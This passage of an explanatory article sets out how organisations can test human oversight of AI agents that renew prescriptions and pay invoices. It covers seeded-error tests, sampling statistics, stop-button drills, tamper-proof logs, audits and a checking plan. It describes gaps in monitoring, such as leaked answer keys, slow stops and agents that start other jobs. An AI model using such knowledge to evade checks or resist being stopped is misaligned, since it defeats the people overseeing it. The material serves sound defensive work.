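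Psychologists separate the last two possibilities with signal detection theory, which distinguishes a person's ability to tell good from bad from the amount of evidence they want before objecting. Under the theory's standard model, reviewer A could catch 80 per cent of errors by becoming stricter, but would then reject about 10 per cent of sound proposals instead of 3 per cent. The override rate would almost triple, but the reviewer would be no better at telling good proposals from bad. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the design of an AI system can shift this threshold while accuracy and agreement with the AI look unchanged, and finds that experts can be affected too.

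Wrong rejections also do harm. Reviewer A stops 120 errors and blocks 294 sound proposals, so, leaving aside A's wages, the review is worth having only if an average error does at least 2.45 times as much harm as an average wrong rejection (294 ÷ 120). A forged bank account easily meets that threshold, but a prescription renewal with a trivial fault may not if a wrong rejection leaves the patient without tablets.

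The override rate is easy to track, and a sudden change can be a sign of a problem. If a physician's rate drops from 4 per cent to zero in a week, someone should find out why. But reaching a particular rate doesn't show that oversight works.

### Planting errors on purpose

A seeded-error test measures what the override rate can't. Someone places known errors among ordinary cases and counts how many the reviewers catch.

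If a reviewer catches all of 29 planted errors, the result supports a detection rate above 90 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A reviewer whose true rate was 90 per cent would catch all 29 only 4.7 per cent of the time (0.9²⁹), and a worse reviewer would do so even less often. Catching all of 28 is not quite enough, because a reviewer with a 90 per cent rate would do that 5.2 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent cutoff. A reviewer who misses one error must catch 45 of 46 to support the same claim.

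Demanding a perfect score would fail many good reviewers, because someone who catches 95 per cent of errors has only a 23 per cent chance of catching 29 in a row. It would also fail nearly everyone who performs as people did in the experiments described earlier, where they caught between 39 and 76 per cent.

A better approach starts from the harm an organisation can accept. If 2 per cent of an agent's renewals are wrong and the clinic will tolerate 0.5 per cent after review, physicians must catch at least 75 per cent of the errors. If they catch at least 27 of 30 planted errors, the clinic can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that they meet that rate. A team that catches 90 per cent of errors in the long run would pass this test only about 65 per cent of the time, so the clinic should repeat a failed test before drawing conclusions about the staff.

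The test also needs plenty of sound cases. A physician who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

All these calculations assume that the planted errors are independent and about as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to arrange. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers built from 100 errors planted in research papers. The first errors were so basic that the AI models caught them immediately. Making better ones required deleting information as well as inserting mistakes, for example by removing the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The same probably applies to tests of human reviewers. A tenfold overdose of lisinopril is too obvious to test a physician much. A more realistic case would leave out the question about new medicines, so that the physician has to notice that the agent never asked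 it.

The best errors to plant are real ones from the past. A firm can take last year's duplicate payments and near-misses, change the names and amounts, and reuse them in the test. Two experts should first independently confirm that each one is an error. Even then, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that the test measures only detection of the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. It does not test whether reviewers would catch a type of fraud that nobody has imagined.

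If software decides which cases people see, testers should insert deliberate errors before that step. If the software sends 80 per cent of the errors to a physician who catches 75 per cent of those, the whole process catches only 60 per cent. Testing the physician alone would give the higher figure of 75 per cent.

Planted test cases are also hard to keep secret. *CrossAudit* (2026) reports a trial of automated checkers on 30 synthetic pieces of work containing 43 planted defects. The researchers registered a digital fingerprint of the answer key beforehand, which would show if anyone altered the key but could not stop anyone reading it. A misplaced file rule undermined the secrecy, and anyone could have rebuilt the key from the public program that generated the defects. The researchers withdrew their claim that the test was sealed. In a clinic, reviewers might spot planted cases because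 every planted patient was born on 1 January or because the cases always arrive on the first Monday of the month. Reviewers should know that tests happen, because secret testing would damage trust, but not which cases are planted.

Planted errors must never reach a patient or a supplier, so AESIA would allow them only in a test environment. A clinic can do this by copying closed cases, without patients' names, into a queue that looks like the normal one but has no connection to the pharmacy.

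Testing takes physicians' time. If one case in ten contains an error, a test with 30 errors needs 300 cases and takes ten hours at two minutes each. At the 2 per cent error rate found in real work, it would need 1,500 cases and take 50 hours. The shorter test probably overstates how well reviewers catch errors, because they may become more alert after finding the first few. Adding 30 planted cases to the real queue is tempting because it would take only an extra hour.

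That shortcut is safer with payments. A firm can give the imaginary supplier a bank account that the firm owns and block payments to it in the bank portal. If a manager approves the false invoice and the block fails, the money only moves between the firm's own accounts. A wrong prescription has no equally harmless version, and reviewing a false case could delay a physician's care of a real patient.

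### What a sample can prove

Seeded errors show how well reviewers detect faults, but someone has to examine a random sample of the agent's real decisions to estimate how many faults it makes.

A sample with no errors only limits how high the error rate is likely to be, as in the earlier example of the invoice agent's unapproved actions. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit for a sample of *n* cases is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

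| Decisions reviewed, with no serious error found | Highest plausible rate of serious errors (95% confidence) | Chance of a clean sample if 0.5% of decisions are seriously wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 61% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 29% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Even if physicians found no serious errors in the 250 reviews in the first phase of Utah's pilot, the true rate could be as high as about 12 in every 1,000 renewals. A harm that affects one patient in 300 has a 43 per cent chance of not appearing in 250 cases.

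Small monthly samples take a long time to reveal a problem. Suppose a clinic issues 2,000 renewals a month, 10 of them seriously wrong, and physicians check 100 at random each month. It takes six months for the chance that no seriously wrong renewal has appeared in the samples to fall to 5 per cent, and by then about 60 patients will have received one.

These figures assume that the physician recognises every error in the sample. If physicians catch only 60 per cent of serious errors, a sample of 250 with no detected errors is compatible with an error rate as high as 2 per cent (1.2 ÷ 0.6), rather than 1.2. Similarly, if they find 6 errors in 500 cases, the best estimate is that there were 10. A clinic therefore needs a seeded-error test to measure how many errors its physicians catch before it can interpret its samples.

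The count must start again when the agent changes. The sample should also come from all the agent's decisions, including refusals and cases it closed without asking anyone.

### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

A test of the stop button should interrupt the agent when stopping could do the most harm, because stopping an idle agent proves only that the button works. For the invoice agent, that moment is after the bank accepts a payment and before the agent marks the invoice as settled. The firm then restarts the agent and checks that it does not pay the invoice again. The clinic could stop the renewal agent halfway through several interviews and check whether each patient hears from a clinician before running out of medicine.

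How quickly an agent must be stopped depends on what it can do in the meantime. Suppose the invoice agent sends a payment every 20 seconds, averaging $400. If stopping it takes five minutes, it will send 15 more payments, worth $6,000. A firm that could bear a loss of only $2,000 would have to stop the agent within 100 seconds. Few people can read an alert, understand it and act that quickly, so the firm would need software that pauses the agent automatically, or a limit on how fast it can pay.

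The test should separately time how long it takes to notice the problem, decide to stop the agent, and halt it. In OpenAI's September incident, most of the delay came after the alert, so a better detector would have saved little time. The test should involve whoever is on duty, including at weekends, and cover any other agents or scheduled jobs the agent has started. It also helps to test a second way to stop the agent, such as cancelling its access at the bank, in case its own controls fail.

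A few successful drills are weak evidence that the stop works. Ten successes in ten attempts show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that it works at least about 74 per cent of the time. Showing that it works at least 95 per cent of the time, with the same confidence, takes 59 successes in a row. A firm can reach that number by automating tests of the technical part in a copy of the system and keeping live drills for the human part.

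Staff's ability to reverse an agent's actions needs a separate test. A firm can send a small payment to its own second account and ask staff to recall it, recording how long this takes and whether the money returns. A clinic can send a prescription renewal for an invented patient through a test connection and try to cancel it before the pharmacy would have dispensed it. If staff need four hours to cancel and the pharmacy usually hands over tablets within two, the clinic shouldn't describe its renewals as reversible.

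One group at the oversight seminar noted that a safe state can be hard to define for systems that don't work in real time. A stop drill should therefore last long enough to carry out the continuity plan that AESIA asks for.

### What the logs have to record

After a failure, an investigator must establish what the agent did, what information it had and what the reviewer saw. AESIA's requirement to record both the proposed and the final action helps, but those records would not show why a manager approved a payment to a fraudster. The following table lists what an investigator would need in that case.

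| Question | What the log must contain |
|---|---|
| What was the agent told to do? | The goal, the standing instructions and any later changes, with the name of whoever made them |
| Which agent was it? | The versions of the model, instructions and tools, and its permissions at the time |
| Where did the account number come from? | The email itself, its sender and the time the agent read it |
| What did the agent do? | Every use of a tool in order, with the data sent, the reply and any refusal or repeated attempt |
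| What did the manager see? | A copy of the approval screen as it appeared |
| What did the manager do? | The decision, the reason, and the times at which the manager opened and closed the case |
| What happened outside? | The bank's reference number and confirmation |
| Did anyone try to undo it? | Every stop, recall and correction, with its result |

The record firms most often forget to keep is a copy of the approval screen. Without it, nobody can later tell whether a manager was careless or never had the relevant facts. The agent also must not be able to edit or delete the log.

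CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, groups the events to record by purpose. These purposes include explaining dangerous situations, identifying possible substantial changes to the system, and helping the deployer monitor it. The draft also provides for continually reassessing the list of events, which suits an agent that keeps acquiring new tools. Smith reports in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that an international standard on AI logging was further along in June 2026, though neither standard was final.

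Full logs create a privacy risk in a clinic because they contain patients' answers and photographs. The clinic will have to restrict who can read the logs and decide how long to keep them beyond the legal minimum.

The simplest way to test a log is to have someone pick a transaction they were not involved in and try to reconstruct it from the records alone. If they can't find out where an account number came from, for example, the firm learns about the gap before it has to investigate a real fraud.

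### Independent audit

An organisation that tests itself chooses the cases, writes the answer key and decides what counts as a pass. An independent auditor should take over at least those three tasks. The auditor shouldn't have sold, configured or approved the agent, and its fee shouldn't depend on the result. CrossAudit gives a small example of the benefit. An AI agent from a different company reviewed the project, and its findings led the researchers to withdraw their claim about secrecy.

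Auditors should begin with records that the agent doesn't control. If they choose payments only from the agent's log, they won't find any that are missing from it, so they should also pick payments from the bank statement and trace them back to the log. For prescription renewals, they can start from the pharmacy's records and from patients who complained or went to hospital.

Two auditors working separately can also estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose they each examine the same 500 renewals. The first finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, with 8 in common. The first auditor found 8 of the second's 10, which suggests that the first detects about 80 per cent of errors. If 12 errors are 80 per cent of the total, there were about 15. Together the two found 14, so they probably missed one. Because this method uses real errors, it can cover kinds that nobody thought to plant. The estimate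 will be too low if both auditors tend to miss the same errors, for example because neither can see a drug that the patient forgot to mention. Giving one of them the full medical record would help.

A hospital group can do this every year. A firm with one bookkeeper might ask its outside accountant to trace 20 payments and watch one stop drill while preparing the annual accounts. This would miss rare errors but reveal a missing log or a stop button that doesn't work.

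### A checking plan for the clinic and the firm

The plan below assumes a clinic with five physicians and 2,000 renewals a month, and a firm whose agent makes 300 payments a day, 40 of which need a manager's approval. The thresholds come from the calculations above and from invented tolerances, so a real organisation would need its own.

For the renewal agent:

| Measure | How often | Threshold | If the clinic misses it |
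|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors: 30 among 300 copied cases | Every quarter, and after a change to the model or approval screen | Physicians catch at least 27 and reject no more than 13 of the 270 sound cases | Retest within two weeks; after a second failure, cut each physician's caseload, improve the screen and suspend the types of renewal they misjudged |
| Random sample: outside physicians check 100 renewals | Every month | No serious error | Suspend that group of drugs, search past renewals for the same fault and contact the patients |
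| Refusals: a physician checks 50 | Every month | No patient goes without medicine because of a wrong refusal | A physician checks every refusal until the clinic fixes the cause |
| Stop drill | Every quarter, including one weekend a year | No renewal leaves after two minutes; a clinician takes over every open request the same day | Run the agent only when staff can take over its queue |
| Reconstruction of 10 renewals from pharmacy records | Every quarter | All 10 complete | Add no new drugs until the log is complete |
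| Override rate and review time | Every week | No pass mark; look into any sudden change | Read a sample of that physician's cases |

For the invoice agent:

| Measure | How often | Threshold | If the firm misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors: 10 false invoices in the approval queue, payable only to the firm's own account | Every month, with results counted each quarter | Managers catch at least 27 of 30 | Retest; after a second failure, require a second approver for large payments |
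| Random sample of 50 payments that nobody approved | Every week | No payment to the wrong party | Check all similar payments and lower the amount that needs approval |
| Match the bank statement to the log and the invoices | Every day | Every payment has one log entry and one valid invoice | Suspend payments until someone explains the difference |
| Stop drill between payment and record | Every quarter | The agent halts within 100 seconds and does not pay twice after restarting | Add an automatic pause or limit how fast the agent can pay |
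| Recall of a small payment to the firm's own account | Twice a year | Staff contact the bank within 30 minutes | Hold payments for an hour before release |
| Reconstruction of 10 payments from the bank statement | Every quarter | All 10 complete | Give the agent no new permissions until the log is complete |

In the clinic, the planted-error test takes each physician about two hours a quarter. The monthly sample takes outside physicians just over three hours in total at two minutes a case, or more if they consult full medical records. If they found no serious errors in six months of samples, that would support a serious error rate below about 0.5 per cent, provided they can recognise serious errors and the agent stays the same. The firm, which samples weekly, could support a similar figure in about three months.

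The medical director and the finance director should sign the thresholds before the first test. Otherwise, a director who sees that physicians caught 22 of 30 errors will be tempted to decide that 22 was enough.
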